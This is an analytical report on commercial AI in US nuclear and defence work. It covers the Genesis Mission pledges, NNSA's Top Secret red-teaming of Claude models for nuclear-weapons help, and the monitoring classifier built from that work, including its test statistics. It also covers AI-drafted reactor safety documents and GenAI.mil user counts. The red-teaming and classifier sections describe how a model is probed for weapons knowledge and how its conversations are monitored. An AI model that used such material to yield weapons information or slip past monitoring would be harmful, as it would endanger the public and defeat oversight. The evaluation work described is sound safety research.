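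Some companies went beyond signing a memorandum and offered their products. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, offered scientific AI tools to laboratory researchers, according to the Particle News summary *White House, DOE Secure MOUs With 24 Tech Firms for Genesis Mission*. A laboratory still has to accept such an offer.

| Date | Announcement | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Memoranda with 24 organizations | An intention to cooperate |
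| February 2026 | Genesis Mission Consortium | A forum for members |
| 22 July 2026 | Over $800 million in partner commitments | Offers of computing, model access and other support |
| 22 July 2026 | First project teams | Selection for negotiations over an award |
| 8 October 2026 | $2.4 billion from 11 partners | Offers of AI tools and computing credits |

The Department of Energy (2026) reported that by July 2026 the consortium included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies and other organizations. Membership gives a laboratory a way to meet suppliers, but it does not mean the laboratory can use the AI companies' models. When the department launched the consortium, it described working groups, annual meetings, workshops and technology showcases.

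### Pledges and delivery

The dollar figures also need care because the commitments consist of AI tools and credits for computing time. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, nevertheless refers to companies "putting more money into" the mission. The article reported that Nvidia had committed $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, which leaves $700 million of the $2.4 billion total for the other eight partners, including Anthropic and Google.

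Companies normally value such credits at their own prices. Suppose a company pledges $100 million in credits and scientists use a tenth of them before they expire. The company has kept its promise, but the laboratories have received only $10 million worth of computing, which cost the company less than that to provide. Measuring how much help researchers got would require a record of the credits they used. The $2.4 billion may also include some of July's $800 million, so adding the two figures could count the same pledges twice.

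The White House ordered agencies in February never to do business with Anthropic again, but in October it announced a package of partner contributions that included one from the company. Anthropic was clearly back in favour with at least part of the government. However, its pledge to the consortium is not evidence about Claude accounts at Livermore.

DOE also announced projects before delivering the resources for them. In October, the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reported a first-year total of 297 projects. According to Wilkinson, companies were on more of the initial 278 teams than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits were, so industry is certainly involved. But DOE had warned in July that selection "is not a commitment" to provide funding, and that it could cancel negotiations for any reason. In the same notice, it wrote that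 successful teams "will gain access" to the Genesis platform and to AI models from industry partners, which means they did not yet have it.

The platform is supposed to connect DOE's supercomputers, experimental facilities, data and AI systems. In July, DOE described the mission as having "rapidly advanced from concept to execution". In September, DOE's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a web page that the department updates, still described the platform as something it "is building". The two statements are compatible if "execution" means construction had begun. DOE did not, in either text, name a commercial model that scientists could already use through the platform or report how many scientists were using one.

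*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is an interview with the mission's director, Darío Gil, about what it had achieved and what remained to be done. Gil set out his vision for an "Internet of Science" and rejected reports that his office was diverting research money to Genesis. By then, DOE had assembled a consortium, selected a first group of projects and collected large pledges from industry. Individual laboratories also had working AI tools, but some, including the OpenAI models on Venado, predated the mission, so they are not evidence that the Genesis agreements had delivered anything.

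The nuclear and military parts of the mission are at least as easy to overstate. FedScoop reported that when other agencies joined in July 2026, the new list of research challenges included using AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components, and that the Pentagon was on track to commit over $200 million that fiscal year. The challenges are problems the government wants researchers to solve, so citing this one as evidence that AI agents from any of the 24 companies are designing weapons components would be premature.

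## Anthropic's nuclear risk tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration

In 2024, NNSA began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The tests took place on a Top Secret system and led to a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 and runs it on ordinary users' conversations with Claude.

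In these tests, NNSA examined a model as a possible danger, whereas staff at Los Alamos and Livermore received one to help with their own work. An NNSA expert who asks Claude how to build a bomb and records the answer is testing what Claude would tell a stranger. A nuclear weapons agency is then using Claude in a Top Secret setting for a named task, but NNSA could run the same test on a model that it would never let its own weapons designers use.

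### Why press accounts confuse testing with use

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) was the first report of the tests. It correctly described them as red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. But it also reported Anthropic's belief that a frontier model had never before "been used in a top secret environment", a phrase that sounds like operational use when quoted alone. A week earlier, Anthropic had announced a separate partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to intelligence agencies for operational use.

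The confusion was worse in August 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the partners had spent over a year looking for ways to "safely deploy Claude in top secret environments", but Anthropic had described the work as an assessment of whether its models could help nuclear weapons spread. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) said the classifier could block conversations about, for example, building nuclear reactors, although Anthropic had listed nuclear energy among the harmless subjects.

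Anthropic is partly responsible for the confusion between its nuclear risk tests and other uses of AI in nuclear work. When it introduced an advisory council on national security, it listed the NNSA partnership in the same sentence as its Pentagon award and the Livermore deployment, all as steps to speed up the adoption of AI. NNSA also has operational uses for AI. The Department of Energy's *AI* web page describes surrogate models, fast approximations of slow simulations, that help maintain the nuclear stockpile. Through its *Genesis Mission partnership*, Anthropic also offers DOE researchers access to Claude for work that includes nuclear technology. A headline containing "Anthropic", "nuclear" and "Energy Department" could therefore be about the risk tests or about one of these other projects.

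### The Top Secret evaluation

NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025, according to Axios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on that model's abilities and safety, dates the formal partnership to February 2024. The dates could both be right if the partners signed an agreement two months before testing began. The tests ran on Top Secret Amazon servers that DOE already maintained, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, which excerpts a WIRED article.

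The secrecy has a practical reason. To test whether Claude gives away a weapons secret, an expert has to know the secret and may have to include part of it in the question. The expert's assessment of the answer is also sensitive, because an outsider could learn from it which of Claude's statements about bombs are correct.

Wendin Smith, an NNSA associate administrator, told Axios on the record that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". This is useful support from a body that doesn't sell Claude, but the quote does not cover the Top Secret setting or whether the test was the first of its kind.

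The claim that Anthropic was first comes from the company itself, and it narrowed over time. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in its March 2026 lawsuit against the government, describes the company as the first frontier AI laboratory to work with DOE on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. This leaves open whether another agency had already used or tested a competitor's model in such a setting. DOE, a defendant in the case, could contest the statement but has little reason to, because the point matters little to the outcome.

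Anthropic does not publish the results, and it doesn't have all of them. According to the system card, NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude 3 Sonnet's answers would be almost useless to a bomb-maker or seriously worried the testers.

### How the partners built the classifier

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the main technical account, describes how the red-teaming led to the classifier. After a year of tests, NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's team, which used it to build the classifier.

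The partners then had to test the classifier, but NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number as more than 300. Anthropic ran the artificial prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked the resulting labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

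In what Anthropic called preliminary testing, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

The test mainly measures how well Anthropic turned NNSA's list into software. The prompts were based on NNSA's examples and the classifier on its indicators, so if someone in a weapons programme asked about something NNSA had not thought of, the classifier would miss it and the test would not show the failure. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had already used the test prompts to improve the classifier. Axios reported that the company used artificial prompts both to train and to test it. If they were the same prompts, the published score overstates how well the classifier works.

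### What the accuracy figure measures

Most reports led with the 96%, which is the least informative of the three figures because it depends on the mix of prompts in the test. The published rates are enough to work out that mix. If *h* is the harmful share of the prompts, then

0.948*h* + 1 × (1 − *h*) = 0.962

and *h* is 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would be harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

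Real use has a very different mix of harmful and harmless conversations from the test set. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but catches no harmful conversations. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are more useful than accuracy because they do not depend on the mix, but they are easy to confuse. Axios had to correct its article after describing the 5.2% error as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged rather than harmful ones it had missed.

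The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence, because the test included only about 81 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 44% chance of flagging none of the 81 (0.99^81), and one that wrongly flags 3.6% would have about a 5% chance. The result is therefore compatible with a true false-alarm rate between zero and about 3.6%, even if real conversations resemble the artificial ones.

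### False alarms when harm is rare

As an illustration, if 100 out of 100,000 Claude conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of them at its published detection rate. The number of harmless conversations it flagged would depend on its false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmless share of all flags |
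|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the test result) | 95 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 91% |
| 3.6% | 95 | 3,596 | 97% |

If the published rates hold exactly, every flagged conversation is harmful. But a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make about half of the flags wrong, and a rate of 1% would make more than nine in ten wrong. If harmful conversations were one tenth as common, a 1% false-alarm rate would make 99% of the flags wrong.

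The false-positive rate in real use is not zero. Anthropic reported that during events in the Middle East that drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. Anthropic did not publish how many conversations were wrongly flagged, so nobody outside the company can tell which row of the table is closest to the actual rate.

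The second step makes a high false-alarm rate more tolerable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same principle in another of the company's safeguards. A first filter that uses little compute can raise more false alarms because a more accurate one checks whatever it flags before Claude refuses anything. The nuclear classifier seems to work in a similar way. Semafor and the trade publication Exchange Monitor, in its *Morning Briefing* (2025), reported that it can block conversations, but Anthropic's technical account describes monitoring and review and does not mention blocking.

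Anthropic described an unplanned test as evidence that the classifier catches real problems. Some of its red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, entered deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the artificial test because nobody had designed the prompts for this classifier. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were or how many the classifier missed, and the red-teamers, unlike spies, were not trying to avoid detection. Anthropic also did not describe catching a real attempt to get help with a weapon, though it might have good reason not to disclose one.

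### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can redo the arithmetic above, but they cannot inspect the indicators, the test prompts or the flagged conversations. Asking the public version of Claude nuclear questions would not help much, because a refusal could come from the model's training, and a user would probably never find out if their conversation went to a reviewer.

The extent of the monitoring is also hard to verify. In August 2025, Anthropic called the classifier an "experimental addition" that monitored "a percentage" of Claude traffic, which could mean 2% or 90%. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its biological weapons filters had not covered conversations with its contractors. The gap affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier,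 according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review of the disclosure on the security blog rud.is. There is no evidence that the nuclear classifier, which is separate from these filters, had a similar gap. But if Anthropic can overlook a missing safeguard for that long, its statement that a safeguard is deployed doesn't establish that the safeguard covers all the traffic it should.

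### Objections to secret tests

One reason for distrust is that NNSA helped build the classifier whose results it checked. NNSA is more credible than Anthropic because it doesn't profit from selling Claude, but it would share the embarrassment if the classifier failed. A model might also produce a reassuring result only because it never saw weapons secrets in training and so cannot recite them. That result would be little evidence about whether a more capable successor could work them out from published physics.

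NNSA can partly answer the second problem, because it tested successive Claude models and could have noticed an improvement. The usual defence of the secrecy is that publishing the questions would help the people the tests are meant to stop. This is a convincing reason to withhold the questions and answers, but a less convincing reason to withhold basic facts such as which models NNSA has tested, when it tested them and how many questions it asked.

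Others may worry about a private company holding this kind of knowledge. Even a sanitized list of indicators shows what a weapons agency considers important, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably want it. To address this, the partners had NNSA choose what to put on the list and keep the detailed results to itself. This protects the secrets but leaves Anthropic dependent on NNSA's judgment. As of February 2026, Anthropic ran no nuclear evaluations of its own, according to its system card.

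Chatbots also may not add much to the danger. The WIRED article excerpted by Briefly notes that the basic science is 80 years old and that North Korea built its bomb without a chatbot's help. A bomb also requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which no chatbot can supply. Smith argued that there is "a national security imperative" in testing whether AI produces outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. The two views are compatible, since a test can be worth doing even if the model is probably harmless. But they support different interpretations of a good score, either that the safeguards work or that there was little to guard against.

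### The partnership after February 2026

The last clear description of the partnership as ongoing is in the February 2026 system card. On 6 March, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the company corrected some benchmark scores in that document but listed no change to the nuclear passage. This is only weak evidence that the partnership survived that first week, because someone correcting benchmark scores had no particular reason to look at that passage.

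Salem's report that day on DOE's review of its dealings with Anthropic mentioned the classifier project, but the NNSA spokesperson's reply did not. The order concerned agencies' use of Claude, and it is unclear whether that included testing Claude for danger. Anthropic runs the classifier, so the company could have kept using it even if NNSA had withdrawn completely.

Anthropic's own priorities were changing at the same time. Earlier versions of its safety policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but the weapons thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover only chemical and biological ones. This version took effect on 24 February, three days before the president's order, so it was not a response to the order. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, covers four priority threats, none of them nuclear.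 The company explained that it favours threats that are both highly likely and highly damaging, and in which AI plays a clear part. It may have concluded that nuclear weapons do not meet this standard, perhaps because the materials are so hard to get. It also wrote that it continues to work on other risks, so the change does not mean that it switched the classifier off.

It is unclear from the public record whether NNSA has tested any Claude model released since February 2026. This matters more for Anthropic than for most companies because it had left nuclear testing entirely to NNSA. If NNSA stopped testing and Anthropic did not start its own tests, the newer and much more capable models may have had no specialist nuclear evaluation.

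### Tests of other companies' models

In its technical account, Anthropic promised to share its method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so that other AI companies could build similar safeguards. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise is not evidence that any company has adopted the method. In its 2025 announcements, Anthropic did not name a second company working with NNSA on such a classifier.

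Other companies' models may have gone through similar tests. In August 2024, OpenAI, like Anthropic, signed an agreement for the government's AI Safety Institute to test its models for national security risks before release. That October, President Biden called on DOE and other agencies to test AI for safety in classified settings. Axios reported both developments but did not describe a nuclear risk test of an OpenAI model. NNSA could have tested another company's model without announcing it, and that company would have had little to publish beyond the fact that the test took place.

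## Commercial AI in civil nuclear licensing and power plants

Civil nuclear work leaves more public records than weapons work, so outsiders can check more of what companies and agencies announce about it. Idaho National Laboratory is testing a Microsoft tool that drafts safety documents for reactors, and the Diablo Canyon power plant in California has a generative AI tool for searching its records. Neither tool controls a reactor.

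The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States, while the Department of Energy (DOE) authorizes reactors at its own sites. Both require a written analysis of what could go wrong and how the design prevents or limits it. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NRC's review of one small reactor design, NuScale, took over 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages.

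### The Idaho drafting tool

Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced on 16 July 2025 that it would use Microsoft's tool to generate the engineering and safety reports that developers submit with licence applications. The laboratory said that the tool assembles documents from existing material but does no safety analysis of its own, and that people check the result. Chris Ritter, who runs scientific computing and AI there, said the laboratory looked forward to "early research" on whether generative AI suits licensing.

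Sinha Roy and colleagues at the laboratory wrote the plan for that research. The tool comes with commercial language models "such as gpt-4o", which users can replace with others on Microsoft's Azure cloud. GPT-4o was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in May 2024, but no longer was when the laboratory announced the project 14 months later. The plan therefore doesn't support the label "frontier AI", though the label might become accurate if the laboratory switches to a newer model.

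Staff upload design documents and calculations. For each section of the report, the tool finds relevant passages and the model writes the section from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The team wants to connect the tool to live project databases in later stages so that it always draws on the current design.

The trial document is the preliminary safety analysis for DOME, a facility in Idaho for testing small experimental reactors. DOE has already approved a version written by people, so the team can compare the AI version with it. Safety analysts who had no part in the approved version will score the AI version for accuracy, completeness and speed. DOE staff will later conduct a "mock review" of a version in a different format, using the criteria they apply to real submissions.

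This is a good design, but it may make the tool look better than it is. The team will choose the sources for each section by consulting the approved analysis and the people who wrote it. A developer preparing a first safety analysis has no approved analysis to consult and must work out which sources matter. DOE also funds the project, so its staff would be judging a tool that their department has promoted.

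The plan's 50% figure is the one most likely to be repeated. According to the plan's summary, the laboratory's approach "has the potential" to cut both drafting and review times by as much as 50%, but the plan contains no trial or calculation to support the number. Eight days after the date on the revised plan, the Department of Energy (2026) attributed the 50% to "a recent study", directly after a sentence about "early wins", so a reader could easily mistake a projection for a result. Halving has also become an official target. DOE's largest Genesis Mission award went to an Idaho-led project that aims to halve reactor development times, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

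Microsoft describes Idaho National Laboratory as an early adopter that "is streamlining the review process". The laboratory has adopted the tool for testing, but the mock review had not yet taken place in March 2026, so the plan for it is not evidence that any review had become faster.

### 208 pages in one day

The strongest measured result of 2026 comes from another tool, Gordian, which the start-up Everstar built on Azure. In March, the Department of Energy announced that Gordian had converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into material for an NRC licence application. Gordian produced the 208-page document in one day, and DOE said a team would usually need four to six weeks. An expert then checked it for accuracy, consistency and missing information.

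Four to six weeks is 20 to 30 working days, so the saving appears to be 95% to 97%. However, the single day covers only generating the text. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), experts had also written detailed instructions that governed each step. DOE did not publish how long they spent writing these instructions or checking the draft. The saving depends heavily on how much more of this work the AI draft needed than a human draft would have.

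| Extra expert time | Saving if people need 20 days | Saving if people need 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 97% |
| 5 days | 70% | 80% |
| 10 days | 45% | 63% |
| 15 days | 20% | 47% |
| 20 days | −5% | 30% |

The instructions are reusable, so the extra time should fall with each new document. The baseline is also uncertain, because DOE compared Gordian with a typical team and did not time an actual team on the same task. A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the reviewer judged the result to be what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", or first draft. If the usual four to six weeks produce something more polished, the comparison overstates the time the AI saved.

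The 208-page output was only chapter 5 of a licence application, although FedScoop described it as the application itself. It has about one page for every 10,000 in the NuScale review. The team used open-source documents, whereas a real application would involve confidential design data and need a secure system.

DOE's announcement omitted an important weakness. The spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian needed refinement in distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs between 700 and 750 °C and must never exceed 900 °C. If a document gave 900 °C as the top of the normal range, the number would come from a real source, but an operator who relied on it would have no safety margin. This weakness is hard to reconcile with DOE's assurance that Gordian's output is "computed and verified, not inferred".

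No regulator has accepted the document. FedScoop lists the NRC among the collaborators, but DOE's announcement does not. In April the team was still trying to set up a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing. The document describes a generic design, so the NRC had no actual reactor to license. Neither DOE nor Nuclear News names the language model inside Gordian, so calling it frontier AI would be a guess.

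### A search engine at Diablo Canyon

In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which owns Diablo Canyon, announced Neutron Enterprise, a tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, described it as essentially an AI-powered search engine, according to Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation's first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon*. Atomic Canyon had trained its search models on 53 million pages of public NRC documents. These models turn sentences into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An engineer who asks how often to test a pump can find a passage about "surveillance intervals", even though the question and the passage share hardly any words.

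Such specialized search models are not frontier models. The word "frontier" appears in accounts of the project because Atomic Canyon trained them on a supercomputer named Frontier, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* describes. The tool also summarizes what it finds, which requires a language model that can write. The name FERMI refers to the search models and does not identify that language model.

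Latitude Media wrote that PG&E had "rolled out" the model on the day of the announcement, but Utility Dive reported that the initial deployment would begin in early 2025. By April 2025, PG&E had installed the Nvidia chips and expected "full deployment" by the third quarter, according to The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear power plant* (2025). Only then would the tool search and summarize the plant's own instructions and reports, the records for which PG&E had most reason to buy it.

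The Markup's headline is also broader than PG&E's claim. The company's announcement, republished by BenitoLink as *PG&E launches generative AI solution for nuclear energy sector at Diablo Canyon*, claims the first "on-site generative AI deployment" at an American nuclear plant. "On-site" presumably excludes plants whose staff use AI over the cloud. Southern Nuclear, for instance, has deployed Microsoft Copilot agents across its fleet, according to Microsoft.

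Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, told The Markup that the tool was a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker". According to these accounts, it is not connected to the plant's controls, but a technician who follows the wrong version of a procedure could still make a mistake on real equipment. Executives told Utility Dive that the tool might eventually play a more direct role in plant operations. The Markup reported that some lawmakers and AI experts wanted more guardrails.

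PG&E's goal was to cut searches from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM. Zawalick estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching before the tool was introduced. At 2,000 working hours a year, that equals seven or eight full-time jobs, which is the most the tool could save even if every search became instant. If a typical search took two hours, staff would be doing only about 20 a day across the whole plant. The hours-to-seconds comparison may well be right for difficult searches, but measuring the total saving would require search records from before and after the launch.

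Atomic Canyon has since built a related assistant, NIVA, for the rest of the industry. In March 2026 it was still a pilot, and Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, labelled every screenshot "unverified output". In August, the company and three industry groups announced "fleetwide availability", according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). This means that plants belonging to the groups have access to NIVA, not that all of them use it, although Axios did name Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, as a user. The pilot's plans included help with troubleshooting faulty components, which is closer to operations than document search is. But World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two assistants at launch, which answer questions from industry guidance and search past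 operating experience.

### What the NRC's public files can show

Outsiders can learn a lot from the NRC's correspondence with reactor developers, much of which the agency publishes in an online library called ADAMS. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) analysed 1,236 documents from applications by NuScale, Holtec, X-energy, Kairos and others, including audit reports and developers' answers to the NRC's questions. It also distinguished applications held up by missing NRC guidance from those held up by missing vendor data. Writing documents faster would do little to shorten either kind of delay.

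An outsider could use these files to compare applications drafted with and without AI, counting the months from submission to decision and the questions the NRC asked. This would be a better test of time saved than pages per day, because if AI saved a developer six weeks of drafting but led to two extra months of questions, the project would finish later.

This comparison of review times would have to allow for policy changes. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, contrasts NuScale's seven-year licensing process with the 18 months that a May 2025 executive order allows for a decision. That order should shorten reviews whether or not anyone uses AI.

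In June 2026, Basia Sall, chief data officer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), said that AI was cutting months off review times (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). She has better access to the records than any vendor, but she also helps lead the agency's AI work. But in January, the NRC (2026) had listed ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini as "pre-deployment", for testing on non-sensitive material, and in March, Sall told FedScoop (2026) that adopting AI too fast "would actually set us back". The savings may have come from other software, such as SimplifAI, an internal tool that the NRC introduced in 2025, or the agency may have adopted the commercial tools quickly that spring. Either way, her claim is about how the NRC reviews applications, so it is not evidence that the NRC has accepted one written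 by AI.

The public files are incomplete because developers can ask the NRC to remove trade secrets from them, and the NRC also withholds plant security details that could help an attacker. An outsider may therefore learn that a developer calculated a safety margin without seeing the numbers behind it. Outsiders also can't always tell from a filing whether AI helped to write it, so it is hard even to sort applications for the comparison above.

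The files also provide limited help with Idaho's trial and Diablo Canyon's search tool. DOE authorizes the DOME facility, so its safety analysis goes to DOE, not the NRC. PG&E's search logs are internal company records.

### Hidden errors and human review

In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues against using generative AI for licensing. It says that tiny mistakes in safety documents can have catastrophic consequences, and cites the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where relatively minor equipment failures grew into a partial meltdown because operators lacked the information and training to respond correctly. Its deeper objection is that the people responsible for a plant come to understand its risks by producing the documents, and a company that generates the text with AI may not gain that understanding.

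DOE replies that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Gordian must cite its sources and flag missing information. The evaluators at Idaho plan to trace the text back to its sources and check it with several groups of specialists.

This kind of review works best on errors that are visible on the page, such as a number that doesn't match its source. It is less reliable when a number is genuine but is given the wrong meaning, as with Gordian's safety limits, or when the draft omits a hazard that the sources never mention. A careful reviewer who found 90% of the serious errors in a draft containing 20 would still miss two. People's drafts contain errors too, so AI and human drafts should be compared by how many errors remain after review. DOE did not publish an error count for Gordian's draft or for a comparable human one. The Idaho trial could provide a count for AI drafts,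 and a tougher version would plant known errors in the draft and count how many the reviewers find.

AI Now's point about understanding is harder to test. DOE intends to shift experts from drafting to reviewing, but Idaho's evaluators will score only the document, not the engineers' knowledge of the reactor. To test the point, someone would have to question both engineers who had written an analysis and engineers who had only checked one. The objection is weaker against Idaho's tool than against AI that does the safety analysis itself, because Idaho's engineers still have to do the calculations that the tool assembles.

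## User numbers and launch dates on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil

The nuclear weapons laboratories publish very little about how many people use their AI models. The Pentagon publishes much more about GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial models, and officials gave a new user figure every few weeks for much of 2026. The figures range from 1.1 million to more than 2 million, and they cannot all be right if the officials were using words in their ordinary sense.

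### What the portal offers and to whom

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) introduced it as the first of several frontier models. ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon has approved all three for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. According to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), staff can chat with a model, ask questions about documents they upload, run longer research tasks and return to old conversations.

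At least some of the models on GenAI.mil are recent. Joshua Marcuse, director of defense strategy at Google Public Sector, wrote in CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) that Google gave the Pentagon Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, the day it released the model to the public. This is a vendor's claim, but anyone with access to the portal could easily contradict it if it were false. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, so the claim doesn't show that staff get the company's most capable model as quickly.

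Estimates of how many people are eligible to use GenAI.mil vary. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) gives a figure of more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, used 3.5 million in June. Marcuse wrote that 1.7 million users were more than 42% of "the total defense population", which implies about 4 million people. The three totals probably include different numbers of contractors and reservists. Coast Guard members can reportedly access the portal too, but the Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so the Pentagon's total may not include some users.

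Staff were also under pressure to log in. On launch day a pop-up on their screens read "I want YOU to use AI", and at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers were behind it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The message was genuine, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the workforce that he expected everyone to log in and use AI every day. By February the Navy had made GenAI.mil its mandated platform and the Air Force was retiring its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Some people therefore signed in because their boss told them to or because their old tool was going away, so the number of users doesn't show how many found the portal useful.

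### What each user figure counts

Most official figures count everyone who has ever used the portal, but the wording varies. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, gave a number of "discrete users" in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The May press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* and a June notice from CDAO (2026) both gave the number of personnel who "have used" GenAI.mil. In August, the Department of War wrote that it had "onboarded" its unique users, which could include people who only opened an account. Stanley (2026), who testified to a House subcommittee as head of the office that runs the portal, referred only to "users" in his *Written Statement for the Record*.

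Other figures describe current use. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day". In September, Harper quoted James Mazol's estimate of near-daily users. Soon afterwards, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported a weekly user count from the Pentagon's top AI officer.

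| Date in 2026 | Figure | Source | What it appears to count | Share of 3 million | Share of 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 1.1 million | DefenseScoop | Ever used | 37% | 31% |
| 23 April | Over 1.2 million | DefenseScoop | Ever used | 40% | 34% |
| 1 May | Over 1.3 million | DefenseScoop | Ever used | 43% | 37% |
| 14 May | Over 1.2 million | Stanley | Ever used | 40% | 34% |
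| 12 June | 1.5 million | DefenseScoop | Described as daily use | 50% | 43% |
| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | CDAO | Ever used | 53% | 46% |
| 31 August | Over 1.7 million | Department of War | Ever used | 57% | 49% |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | Harper | Used nearly every day | 17% | 14% |
| 24 September | Over 2 million | Graham | Used in one week | 67% | 57% |

Only the "ever used" rows can be compared with one another. In the first eight weeks, 1.1 million people used GenAI.mil, but only about 200,000 more did in the three months to 1 May. Growth picked up again in early summer. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Stanley put the total at almost 1.7 million on 30 June.

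A cumulative total cannot fall, so the drop between 1 May and 14 May must come from the reporting. Stanley's testimony probably used April's numbers, because officials usually have to clear such documents well in advance. A cumulative total also includes people who tried the portal once in December and people who have since left the Pentagon. With enough turnover, it could eventually exceed the size of the workforce.

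Michael's 1.5 million is almost certainly another cumulative total that he described as daily use. It falls between the totals of 1.3 million in May and 1.6 million in late June. The number of prompts (questions or instructions that users type) also supports this. CDO Magazine reported on 22 May that the portal had processed more than 57 million prompts, which is about half a million for each of the roughly 115 working days since the launch. That would mean an average of half a million daily users if each sent only one prompt a day, or 100,000 if each sent five. Use was growing, so the June numbers would have been higher, but 1.5 million people sending just two prompts a day would have sent six times the earlier average.

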